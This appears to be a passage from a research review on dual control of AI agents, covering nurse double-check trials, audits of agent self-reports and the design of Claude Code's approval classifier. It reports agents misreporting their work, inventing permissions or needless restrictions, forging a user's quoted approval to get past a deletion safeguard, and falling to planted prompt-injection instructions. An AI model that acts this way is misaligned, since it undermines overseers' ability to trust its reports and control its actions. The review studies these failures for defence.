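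*A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses to single or double checks in a simulation. Double checks helped, but most pairs who did them still missed a planted error. Seven of the 21 caught it, compared with two of the 22 pairs assigned to single checks.

*Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026), a randomized trial by Westbrook and colleagues, made the double checks independent. It ran 41 two-hour simulations with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. Each pair of nurses used both single and double checking, in random order, with errors planted among the medicines.

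| Nurses | Errors caught with a single check | Errors caught with an independent double check |
|---|---|---|
| All | 66% | 78% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73% | 67% |
| Five years or more | 63% | 83% |

The improvement came entirely from the experienced nurses. The small decline among the others could be chance, but they clearly did not get the benefit a second check should have brought. The trial found signs of loafing, especially among these others, who caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when going first in a pair. So the first person may relax because a second will follow, just as the second relaxes because the first is reliable. The experienced nurses also did worse on their own, so they had more room to improve, which explains part of the difference between the groups. An independent check added about five minutes for each set of medicines.

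Westbrook concludes that hospitals should stop making double checks mandatory and let nurses decide when they need one. She points to an American children's intensive care unit that dropped its mandatory checks and saw no rise in errors, deaths or length of stay over 40 months and 4,417 patients. She estimates that second checks at one hospital used about 300 hours of nursing time a day.

Her case is strong against the checks nurses actually carry out, but weaker against independent checks, which caught more errors in her own trial. She stresses that each nurse was about 10% less likely to spot an error in a pair than alone, but a patient benefits if either nurse spots it. Her better argument is that independent checks are impractical, since the nurses overwhelmingly said they could not do them on a busy ward.

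*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* recommends that the second nurse compare the prepared dose with the original order before looking at the first nurse's check. This is hard on a ward, where two colleagues at the same bedside have to make themselves keep quiet. Software could remove some of that difficulty from payments. An approval page could show the invoice and the old bank details first, and the agent's explanation only after the manager has entered her own view.

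In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025) had 198 people work in pairs to find misrouted trains. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. Both groups did better on tasks that required only matching two items than on tasks that required analysis. This second result favors approval requests that reduce a question to a comparison, such as showing the old account number beside the new one.

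### How much a second person added

Two of these experiments allow a rough comparison between real pairs and pairs whose mistakes are independent. In the nurses' trial, one check caught 66% of errors, so two equally good and independent checks should have caught 89%. The pairs caught 78%. In the first chemical plant experiment, people working alone checked 78% of diagnoses, so two of them working independently should have covered 95%. The pairs covered 87%. In both cases, adding a second person produced about half of the expected gain. The similarity between the two results is probably a coincidence, but a firm that assumes the full gain from a second approver is likely to overestimate how much the pair will catch.

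Pairs came closest to that ideal when each person could see the original evidence, reached an answer before hearing the other's, expected someone to measure their individual work, and had nothing to gain from letting an error through. A manager who reads only an agent's summary doesn't see the original evidence and learns the agent's answer before reaching her own. In most firms, she probably doesn't expect anyone to measure her individual work either.

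An accounts manager could be more or less careful than the participants in these experiments. Schikora's players earned about €14 each, and the students in the chemical plant received €15 or course credit. A manager who could lose her job over €48,200 has more reason to be careful. But participants know that researchers are studying them and have to concentrate for only an hour or two, whereas she may approve payments for years.

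Errors were also far more common than in most real work. The nurses had 640 opportunities to catch an error in 1,160 doses, and the circuit boards had 24 defects in every 80 pictures. If 10 payment requests in 1,000 are fraudulent, an approver could go weeks without seeing one and would get little practice recognizing them.

The checking experiments also left out persuasion. The checkers saw a syringe label or a red mark on a circuit board, not a written argument for approval. Schikora's objectors did face arguments, from a colleague who had one minute to type, and they gave in more often than not.

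## Audits of agents' own reports: how accurately they describe their actions

An AI agent's approval request is a written argument for an action, so its value to a checker depends partly on how often agents misdescribe their actions. Researchers and AI developers now measure this by comparing what agents write with records of what the agents did.

### Why a request may mislead

Suppose the printing firm's agent tells the accounts manager that the supplier has confirmed its new account number, although nobody asked the supplier. The table gives three ways this could happen.

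| Reason | What happened at the printing firm | What would make it rarer |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The agent confused two suppliers, and the other one had confirmed its account | A more capable agent, or clearer records |
| A tendency learned in training | Training rewarded reports of finished checks more than reports of unfinished ones | Rewarding accurate reports |
| Planted instructions | The thief's email contained a line telling any agent that read it to call the account confirmed | Software that stops text in emails from acting as instructions |

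An agent makes an error if it merely treats the thief's email as true. If it follows a command hidden in the email, security researchers call the attack prompt injection. The manager reads the same sentence in every case, so she can't tell which remedy the firm needs.

An agent can write an approval request that is true but leaves out what matters. It may not realize that a changed account number is important, it may have learned that people refuse requests that contain warnings, or it may be following an instruction in an email to keep quiet about the change.

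### Training on approval, and training against deception

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people are likely to approve. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that this training could teach models to persuade human evaluators that wrong answers were correct.

For comparison, the researchers rewarded a model only for correct answers, or for programs that passed every test. Its work became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. Its explanations of answers were often unconvincing, so evaluators chose "unsure". An agent could therefore become better at preparing payments without becoming better at justifying them, and a manager might refuse more of its good requests.

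In a later study, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two OpenAI models to read and reason about rules against deception before acting. According to Futurism, the training made the models deliberately withhold or distort relevant information about 30 times less often. It did not eliminate the behavior, and Apollo Research warns that models increasingly recognize such tests, so some of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary work.

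Models can learn to satisfy other checks besides human raters. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes models that searched online for existing solutions to test problems or wrote programs with the expected answers built in. AISI calls this cheating, though it doesn't necessarily mean that the models intended to deceive, and warns that such behavior could mislead users when success is hard to verify. For example, a payment to a thief looks successful until the real supplier asks for its money.

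### What coding agents write about their changes

Coding agents write a very large number of approval requests. On GitHub, a website where programmers share code, an agent can propose a change by opening a pull request that describes it. The change takes effect only after someone responsible for the project merges it. The reviewer can also read the code itself, so she has better evidence than the accounts manager would have from the agent's summary alone.

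*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) compared descriptions with code in 23,247 pull requests from five agents. It scored each pull request on whether the description's length suited the size of the change, whether the agent had changed the kinds of files it mentioned, and whether the wording fitted the task. The scores indicated a clear mismatch in 406 pull requests, or 1.7%.

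That figure is probably too low. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 600 by hand and found that the score caught only 55% of the clear mismatches, and that 74% of the mismatches it flagged were real. Adjusting for both errors gives about 2.4%. This estimate is still rough, because the sample was not a simple random one and partial mismatches counted as matches. The score would also miss many subtler falsehoods, such as a description that names the right files but is wrong about what the new code does.

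The researchers then classified 432 partial or clear mismatches by hand. In 45% of them, the agent described changes it had not made. In 22%, it left out significant changes, and in 19% the description was incomplete or just standard filler. With the supplier payment, an agent might similarly report a phone call it never made or leave out the new account number.

#### Whether reviewers reject the mismatches

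People accepted 28.3% of the pull requests with a clear mismatch between description and code, and 80.0% of the others. The difference remained when Gong and colleagues controlled for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change. These results don't establish that reviewers catch most misleading descriptions.

But 234 of the 406 mismatches came from one agent, GitHub Copilot, and people merged only eight of those. Excluding Copilot, people accepted about 62% of pull requests with a mismatch and about 82% of those without one. Many of Copilot's mismatches may have been unfinished work. The quick checks that Gong and colleagues recommend to reviewers include confirming that the pull request contains changes and looking for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it".

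Mismatched pull requests also received fewer comments, an average of 0.37 compared with 0.64 for the others. This suggests that reviewers didn't often notice false descriptions, since they probably would have complained more if they had.

Agents' pull requests are usually rejected for more ordinary reasons. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study in which Ehsani and colleagues examined rejected agent pull requests by hand. Most failed because reviewers abandoned them, they duplicated other work, or the code did not build or pass its tests. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that people accepted 83.8% of agents' pull requests and 91.0% of humans'. It attributed most rejections to the project's circumstances, such as another developer having already made the change.

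The 28.3% figure therefore doesn't imply a catch rate of about 72%. Measuring whether people notice a misleading request requires experiments in which researchers know what each reviewer saw.

### Permissions that agents invent in their own notes

An agent on a long task can fill its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. It then writes a handoff summary and continues with that summary in place of most of the earlier history. A mistake about permissions in the summary can affect everything the agent does next. If a manager approves a payment on Monday and withdraws her approval on Tuesday, an agent whose summary mentions only the approval may pay without asking again.

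Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, audited such summaries in simulated office and coding tasks. Each task had a ledger, hidden from the agent, that listed which actions the agent could take freely, which needed approval and which the rules forbade. Software flagged sentences about permissions that seemed to contradict the ledger. Two copies of a Claude model then read the flagged summaries independently, and Chu counted an error only if both found one.

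| Model that wrote the summaries | Summaries with an invented restriction | Summaries with an invented permission |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.7% | 0.9% |

An invented restriction is a nonexistent requirement or prohibition, such as needing approval to publish a document that anyone may publish. An invented permission treats a forbidden or unapproved action as allowed. The rates are probably too low, because the readers saw only summaries that the software had flagged, and they seem to have been strict about confirming errors. When Chu checked 60 items by hand, he found errors in 12 that the two copies had not both confirmed.

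Most of the invented permissions were mistakes that a busy clerk could also make. Of the 42 in the main tests, 18 followed an approval that somebody later withdrew, and 21 followed a remark by a person without authority, such as a colleague saying that a minor change needed no approval.

#### What the invented sentences changed

To test whether these sentences affected later actions, Chu restarted each task from the handoff, running it four times with the original summary and four times with the false sentences replaced by harmless filler. Across two sets of tests, removing invented permissions reduced unauthorized actions from 24 in 120 runs to seven. Replacing other sentences instead made no real difference (25 in 120), and agents that kept the full history took no unauthorized actions.

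The evidence is weaker than those numbers make it look. Chu decided to combine the two sets after seeing the results, and the whole improvement came from one small model. In a later set, unauthorized actions fell only from 17 to 11 in 48 runs, which could easily be chance. Invented permissions led to no unauthorized actions in the two larger models, but nearly all of these cases came from one task, on which the small model also seldom took unauthorized actions.

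Removing invented restrictions from the summary had a smaller effect. In Chu's preplanned test, agents asked for confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the original summary and 119 without the invented restrictions, a difference that was not statistically significant. A follow-up found a somewhat larger drop, but it depended heavily on a few tasks.

Many of these restrictions began when an agent asked to act on the wrong target, for example naming the wrong place to publish a document. The system refused, and the agent concluded that it needed approval. Deleting that conclusion did not give the agent the right target. When Chu wrote the true permission into the summary, including the target, runs with a request fell to 43 of 148.

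Unnecessary requests are safer than unauthorized payments, but they also use up the manager's attention.

#### A change of wording

The agents' instructions included the vague sentence "Some actions need approval," which seems to have encouraged the agents to invent restrictions. Chu replaced it with "Only actions that the rules or the user's request say need approval require it."

With the new wording, the share of summaries with an invented restriction fell from 5.0% to 1.8% in the tasks used to develop the audit, and from 1.8% to 0.3% in new tasks. Agents still made required requests, in 2,205 of 3,840 runs with the old wording and 2,199 with the new.

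The new wording did not make agents safer in other respects. Unauthorized actions did not change significantly, occurring in 244 runs before and 260 after. The new wording also works only where somebody has written down every requirement. If everyone at the printing firm knows that the manager must approve a new account, but no rule says so, the new wording might stop the agent from asking for approval.

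According to Chu, OpenAI reported that some summaries its models wrote during training included instructions to hide failures and to invent missing data without disclosing it. OpenAI flagged such instructions in 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of another's, and said that better grading reduced the rate in later training. No outsider had planted the instructions, so they look more like a learned tendency than an attack.

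### What developers report about their own models

Developers publish their safety test results in documents called system cards. Two from September 2026 give rates for misreporting and related behavior.

| Model | What the testers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Final reports that clearly contradicted what the model had done in training | 0.59% of attempts |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | The same | 0.18% of attempts |
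| GPT-5.6 Sol | Minor misbehavior of any kind in simulated coding work, including exaggerated success | 19.46% of tasks |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same | 13.62% of tasks |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | False data labels in a simulated research task | 36% of runs |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same | 0.17% of runs |

The Claude figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards. The others come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Apollo Research ran the test with data labels, and in some of those runs Astra repeated its false claims or withheld a correction when a person asked follow-up questions.

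Newer models did better in each comparison. OpenAI also tested models on coding tasks chosen to elicit false reports, and GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra.

These rates can't be compared across tests, however. Anthropic counted only blatant contradictions, while OpenAI included many small faults that had nothing to do with reporting. Even a single model's rate can vary widely between tests. Anthropic found clear contradictions in 0.46% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's training attempts, but Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a digest of an earlier Anthropic system card, gives the same model a rate of 65.2% for dishonest summaries of code, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5. A firm that wants to know how often its agent misreports payments would have to test it on payments.

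OpenAI identified misbehavior in the simulated coding work by examining the model's written reasoning, and found elsewhere that Astra was less likely than Sol to write down anything incriminating. Astra may therefore have been flagged less often because it behaved better, because it wrote down less evidence of misbehavior, or both. Apollo Research also cautions against relying on its own low figure, because Astra often recognized that it was being tested.

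#### An approval that nobody gave

In one incident at Anthropic, software required a user's explicit approval before a deletion, and Fable 5.1 met the requirement by attributing to the user a quotation the user had never written. In another case, the model started a second agent and gave it instructions in the user's name, falsely adding that the user had written the text the agent was to post. An automatic safeguard blocked that attempt.

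Anthropic found the model working around restrictions of this kind in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored, and thinks the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. That is rare, but an agent can produce many responses in one task. A firm can avoid invented quotations of approval by recording each approval directly from the manager's click, never from the agent's report that she agreed.

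### How often planted instructions work

The security company Gray Swan tests agents with documents, websites and other material that contain planted instructions. When an attacker had 15 attempts at each scenario, Anthropic reported an estimated 1.0% chance of success against Fable 5.1, and OpenAI reported 8.5% against Astra. The attacker's success rate against Astra's predecessor was 27.0%.

Those tests used a fixed collection of attacks. Gray Swan also trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. It succeeded at least once in 38 of them, and in 36 when Anthropic turned on additional safeguards. Without these safeguards, every successful attack was against an older model that had taken over after Fable 5.1's safety filters stopped a request. Anthropic considers the test much easier for the attacker than real conditions, since real attackers usually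 can't practice on the firm's own system.

The tests mainly count harmful actions, such as stealing data or making an unauthorized payment. But a thief who needs the accounts manager's approval may only need the request to include one misleading sentence or leave out a relevant one. An agent that refuses to send money to a stranger might still follow an instruction to keep its summary short, and so omit what the manager needed to know.

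### Omissions, and requests made before the action

An auditor can detect many false statements by comparing them with a log. If the agent reports a phone call to the supplier, the auditor can check the phone system's records for that call. To count omissions, the auditor first has to decide what the agent should have mentioned.

Checking an agent's description against what it did is fairly easy for code, because the code change contains everything the description could have left out. Payments are harder to check because the tool call doesn't contain the old account number. If the agent didn't mention that the account number had changed, the auditor would notice only if she already thought it mattered and looked at earlier payments.

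Anthropic used another model to judge whether each model it tested had failed to mention facts that the user would clearly find important. The judge scored about 4,100 simulated investigations per tested model. These scores help to compare models, but Anthropic cautions that their absolute values are hard to interpret, so a manager can't use them to estimate what share of approval requests leave out something she needs.

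Most of the system-card measures concern what a model reports after it has finished, when a dishonest report would tend to exaggerate success. A dishonest approval request, written before the action, would tend to play down risk. An agent could avoid one of these faults and still commit the other. Pull requests are the closest to real approval requests, since the agent writes the description before the change takes effect.

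Even a good audit could be misleading if it averaged over all requests. Suppose an agent misdescribes two requests in 1,000, and ten of the 1,000 are harmful. The two misleading descriptions do little damage if they belong to harmless requests, but if both belong to harmful ones, the agent has hidden the problem in 20% of the cases that matter. Two approvers who each miss 20% of visible problems would then let through about 23% of the harmful requests, rather than 4%. To find out how often the agent hides harm, an auditor has to collect harmful requests first and then count the misleading descriptions among them.

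## Experiments and usage records: how people respond to agents' approval requests

Most of the evidence on how people respond to agents' requests comes from programming, where an agent may ask for approval dozens or hundreds of times a day. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can stop before a risky step and show a permission prompt with the proposed command for the user to approve or reject. Because the prompt contains the actual command, it is closer to a system-generated request than to the summary that the printing firm's accounts manager reads.

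### One dangerous command, in plain view

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 testers paid through a research vendor. The testers did coding work in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

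The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. Anthropic ran the same commands through auto mode, in which a second model, called a classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%.

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
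| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Anthropic published the totals, the 800 and the 6, and the other numbers can be found by subtraction. A firm that required both approvals would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than with the classifier alone. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed, rather than six. The testers and the classifier apparently found some of the same commands hard to judge, which is the milder form of common-cause failure.

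Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Some of the decline may reflect which testers got that far, since those who click without reading reach the fiftieth prompt sooner than those who read everything. But an agent largely controls when it asks, so the firm should plan for a refusal rate of about 5% if the agent sends a harmful request after fifty harmless ones.

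Nobody deceived these testers about what the command was, so the experiment measures inattention and the difficulty of recognizing danger. It can't separate the two, because a tester who approved may not have read the command or may not have understood it. The decline over the session suggests that inattention was a large part of the problem. Under dual control, an approver can therefore approve a dangerous command about six times out of seven even when the request is completely truthful.

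The 13.6% catch rate may not apply to people in general. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something. Some may have just wanted to finish. Anthropic was also arguing for its own product, which it made the default a week later. Its article doesn't report how many safe commands the testers or the classifier refused during the experiment, so a firm can't use the comparison to judge how often either would block safe work.

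### People catch more when they expect danger

*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026), a much less formal source, gives a very different number. It reports results from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. Across 409,000 decisions, the average player caught 66.3% of the threats. Players missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the disk.

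The players knew that some commands would be threats, and about 34% were. Each session in Anthropic's experiment had one dangerous command, and participants got no warning. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people had to approve every action of a simulated assistant. Seven of the 18 actions went beyond the user's request, and the screen described each action plainly. People blocked 59.6% of the actions that went too far, a rate between those in the other two studies.

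The game's catch rate is high partly because players refused more requests of every kind. They blocked `rm -rf dist/`, a routine command for deleting old build files, 45% of the time, which would make it hard for a programmer to get much done at work. This was a game without random assignment, and the three studies used different people and different dangers. Still, the gap is large enough that a firm shouldn't assume a catch rate measured in a training exercise will hold in everyday work.

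One result from the game bears on what a request should contain. The command `npm run analyze` runs whatever script the project's settings file stores under the name "analyze". In the game, that script sent data to an outside server, and the agent's log displayed the script just above the prompt. Players approved the command 64.7% of the time. Across three commands of this type, they missed 52.5% of attacks, compared with 28.4% for other similar attacks.

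The evidence was on the screen, a few lines from the button. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a more general problem with agent approval, which is that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action. Similarly, the account number ending in 6614 looks harmless until somebody compares it with last month's.

### What the classifier reads, and what Anthropic hides from it

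The classifier evaluates the same commands as the human but receives different input. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes how the classifier worked then.

Actions that change nothing, such as reading or searching files, go ahead without review, and so do edits inside the project folder, which the user can undo. Everything else goes to a fast filter that answers only yes or no and is told to err toward blocking. If the filter flags an action, the classifier reviews it again, this time reasoning before it decides. It checks the action against more than twenty rules, which prohibit things like destroying data, sending it outside the company or switching off security logs. It then looks for exceptions and for evidence that the user authorized that particular action; a request to "clean up my branches", for example, does not authorize a mass deletion.

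An action goes ahead if either stage clears it. In Sah and Stiglitz's terms this is a polyarchy, which rejects fewer good proposals than a single reviewer would but accepts more bad ones. The fast filter alone blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of a set of dangerous ones. With the second stage added, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of the dangerous ones. The dangerous set held only 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, so the true miss rate could easily be 10% or 30%.

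The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Software removes the tool results and everything else the agent wrote, including its reasoning and its descriptions of the tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's text so that the agent "can't talk the classifier into making a bad call", for instance by arguing that the user had implicitly approved the action earlier. Claude Fable 5.1's invented quotation of a user's approval would never reach a classifier built this way.

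Removing tool results from the classifier's input protects against planted instructions. Suppose a file contains an instruction for the agent to send the project's passwords to a web address for "validation". The classifier never receives the file, so the instruction can't affect the classifier's decision. Its input shows only an agent sending passwords to an outside address, which the user didn't ask for.

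Anthropic also tested the classifier with different inputs. It did worse on the 52 cases when it also received the agent's messages and the tool results. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly requested, because it no longer had information about what the user wanted. This directly tests how agent-written requests affect a checker, in this case a model, which did better without the agent's account. The result may not hold for humans, who may need an explanation to understand a command at all.

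A classifier that sees neither the agent's text nor its tool results can lack facts it needs. If the agent cancels a job called abc123 that the user never mentioned, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the name up or made it up. The supplier payment is a worse case. The classifier would see the manager's instruction to pay the paper supplier and a tool call that names account 6614. It would not see Tuesday's email or last month's account number, because both reached the agent as tool results. Hiding the agent's text stops the agent from persuading the classifier, but the classifier still can't compare the two account numbers unless software supplies last month's from the bank's records.

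In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. One user, for example, had said to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier took that as permission to overwrite the change's history. Chu's agents made similar mistakes about permissions in their own notes.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another approach. This gives a bad action several chances to get through, as with any checker that sees repeated attempts. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user, who then decides on actions the classifier has been blocking. This is a sensible use of her attention if she knows why she is being asked, but otherwise it gives the agent a way around the stricter checker.

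### When someone turns the agent against its user

The testers in Anthropic's experiment could have spotted the danger by reading the prompt. By contrast, Li, Dai and colleagues (*Are You Sure?*, 2026) studied people whose agent was misleading them. They recruited 303 participants online and gave each three of nine tasks, such as choosing the best job candidate, booking travel or answering email. In every task, the researchers had tampered with what the agent read, remembered or used. In the hiring task, one resume contained a hidden note that changed the agent's ranking. In the travel task, a doctored tool description made the agent inflate one company's price so that the agent would recommend another company.

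Participants received one of three warnings:

- a notice at the start that the agent might make mistakes or pose risks
- a small reminder beside every response
- an alert that interrupted them when the agent's output looked suspicious

Afterward the researchers asked whether anything in the agent's output had seemed unusual or questionable, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. Among participants shown the notice, 8.6% noticed something and 2.7% could describe the attack. The share who noticed something was 20.0% with the reminders and 25.0% with the alerts, which interrupted participants at the suspicious moment.

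Alerts helped most when checking was easy. In a web search task, the share of people who noticed the attack rose from 9.8% with the notice to 50% with the alert, but in the travel task it rose only from 7.9% to 15%. Some people who missed the attack said the alerts had made them trust the system more, because a system with warnings seemed well looked after.

Li and colleagues also conclude that technical experts are more vulnerable than other users. With the notice, 6.8% of experts detected an attack, compared with 9.6% of other users. That difference amounts to a few people, so it is weak evidence for the conclusion, though it gives no sign that expertise helped. The results also call for caution because the paper describes three groups of about 100, but its results table lists 183, 60 and 60.

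The study measured whether participants noticed something wrong, and none of them had to approve or refuse a payment. It also had no group with an honest agent, so it's unclear how many people would have answered "unsure" about good output. Comparing the 8.6% with Anthropic's 13.6% can't show how much deception adds. The study does show that people who delegate a task mostly check whether it is finished. Almost none of the participants could say how the agents were cooperating with an attacker.

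### An honest case for whichever option the coin chose

An agent can also steer people without saying anything false. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 analysts work through a statistical problem with an AI coding agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. Four decisions about method and the recommendation itself each had two defensible options. A coin flip determined which option the agent would favor, and the agent made the best honest case for it. The analysts didn't know about the coin flip.

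Participants sided with the agent on 86% of the method decisions, where chance would give 50%. When they had to justify their choices afterward, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. The agent's direct push on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, which could be due to chance.

Following the agent was not a mistake here, because both options were reasonable and the agent had presumably saved the analysts some thinking. Approving a payment to a thief would be a mistake. People often take an explanation in the approver's own words as proof that she has thought about the request, and some firms might require a sentence of explanation with each approval for that reason, but this evidence suggests that the explanation could well come from the agent.

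### What a 97% approval rate can and can't show

According to Anthropic's usage records, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% the company reported in March. This rate alone doesn't prove that users are rubber-stamping requests, as many people assume, because it doesn't show how many of the requests were dangerous.

Suppose 5 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A perfect reviewer refuses those five and approves 99.5%.

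| Reviewer | Requests approved | Dangerous requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses only the five dangerous requests | 99.5% | 5 of 5 |
| Refuses the five, and 25 safe ones from caution | 97% | 5 of 5 |
| Refuses 30 safe requests and none of the dangerous ones | 97% | 0 of 5 |

The last two reviewers have the same approval rate, but one catches every bad request and the other catches none. An auditor who looked only at the approval log could not tell them apart, and might suspect the perfect reviewer of approving requests without reading them.

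Users in the log refuse about 3% of all prompts, and testers in the experiment refused about 5% of clearly dangerous ones late in a session. These are different people in different settings, but if both figures are roughly right for the same person, whether a tired approver refuses a request has almost nothing to do with whether it is dangerous.

Users respond differently to plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents for approval before starting work. A plan is in ordinary language, arrives once per task, and concerns something the user has opinions about. Many users who rejected a plan were surely asking for a different approach, not objecting to a danger, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch dangerous requests either. It does show that users don't approve everything an agent puts before them.

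A quarter of interactive sessions start with approval prompts switched off, and about half of active users have written a rule that lets some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without approval. The 97% therefore covers only the prompts that users still see.

#### What users say they do

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. One participant complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeats the point of working faster.

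Of the 107 respondents, 98.1% were more willing to let an agent read than to let it write, and most said they look harder at requests to write or delete. That caution makes sense for preventing damage, but it does not protect well against theft. Players of Wauters's game missed commands that read password files about three times as often as obviously destructive ones.

#### Harm in flagged sessions

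Anthropic also compared harm with and without human approval. From May to June 2026, it took sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from users who had agreed to share data, and had a model grade each one for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, and that was at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

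This is weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. Suppose that out of 10,000 sessions in each mode, the safety systems flag 500 in auto mode and 150 in manual mode. Then 2.4% is 12 harmful sessions in auto mode, and 6.3% is about nine in manual mode, so manual mode would have fewer. Anthropic doesn't give the number of flagged sessions for either mode, so the percentages don't show which mode leads to more harm.

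### 290 reports of damaged files

Users have reported some of the harm that got through. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. ("YOLO mode" is programmers' slang for letting an agent run without approvals.) Of these, 158 were incidents with confirmed harm and the rest were demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. Agents wiped drives, overwrote code with empty stubs and leaked passwords. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the losses were permanent.

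The researchers sorted the causes into failures of the model, of the software around it, and of the user's review, and a report could have several. The user's review contributed to 105 of the 290:

- In 80 reports, the user had let actions go ahead automatically.
- In 31, the prompt didn't contain enough information to judge the action.

In the larger group nobody was checking, so dual control was absent more than it failed. Users had mostly switched the check off because leaving it on meant hundreds of prompts per session. In the other group somebody did look, and saw something like `python3 setup.py`, which runs whatever the file contains. Zhong and colleagues describe an ordinary build command that could quietly read the user's private login key if one of the project's components were malicious, and reading the prompt carefully would not help the user catch it.

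These are public complaints, mostly from GitHub, so like the bank inquiries they can't be used to calculate a catch rate. They also can't show that uninformative prompts are a smaller problem than missing ones, because a user who approved a command that leaked her passwords may still not know about the leak.

### Drop the prompts, or ask less often and better

Few people who have looked at this evidence want to keep an approval prompt for every step, but they disagree about what should replace it.

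Anthropic responded by letting the classifier approve routine actions. It made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most plans in August 2026, and in October announced the same for most of its Claude apps. Eric Brandwine, a security executive at Amazon, argued in June for giving humans a different role. According to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, he expects people who approve agents' actions all day to go from good to poor quite quickly, as nurses do with alarms that usually mean nothing. He prefers what he calls "accountability end to end". Every agent at Amazon has its own identity, the logs record on whose behalf it acted, and whoever deployed it is responsible for what it does.

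The case for dropping prompts is strong for routine coding. A check that catches 5% of dangerous commands late in the day, and is absent from a quarter of sessions, is not worth hundreds of interruptions. It may even do harm if the firm lets the agent do more because a human is nominally watching (Sagan's overcompensation). Agents also produce too much to read. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) estimate in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half the work week to read everything their agents produce.

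Accountability works differently from approval, though. It gives the person who deploys an agent a reason to set it up carefully, which may do more good than many approval clicks, but it does not stop a payment that is already on its way to a thief. Amazon has also moved toward more approval. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that the company added reviews by senior engineers after a series of outages linked to AI-assisted changes.

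The other camp accepts that people tire and concludes that they should receive fewer, more informative requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a modeling study with no human participants, finds that when a reviewer gets worse with each request, sending her more of them can make the system less safe. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that most prompts in actual products show a raw command on a single line, so users have been making poor decisions with very little information. Zhong and colleagues would let the agent work on a provisional copy of the files and have the user review the combined changes at the end. Salerno and colleagues add that software shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a preference, because they may only be a sign of fatigue. Later trials have tested some of these more informative requests on people.

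In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that a classifier works better than asking the user to confirm constantly, but he notes that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through and wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He would rather limit what an agent can reach, so that safety doesn't depend on a classifier or a tired human being right.

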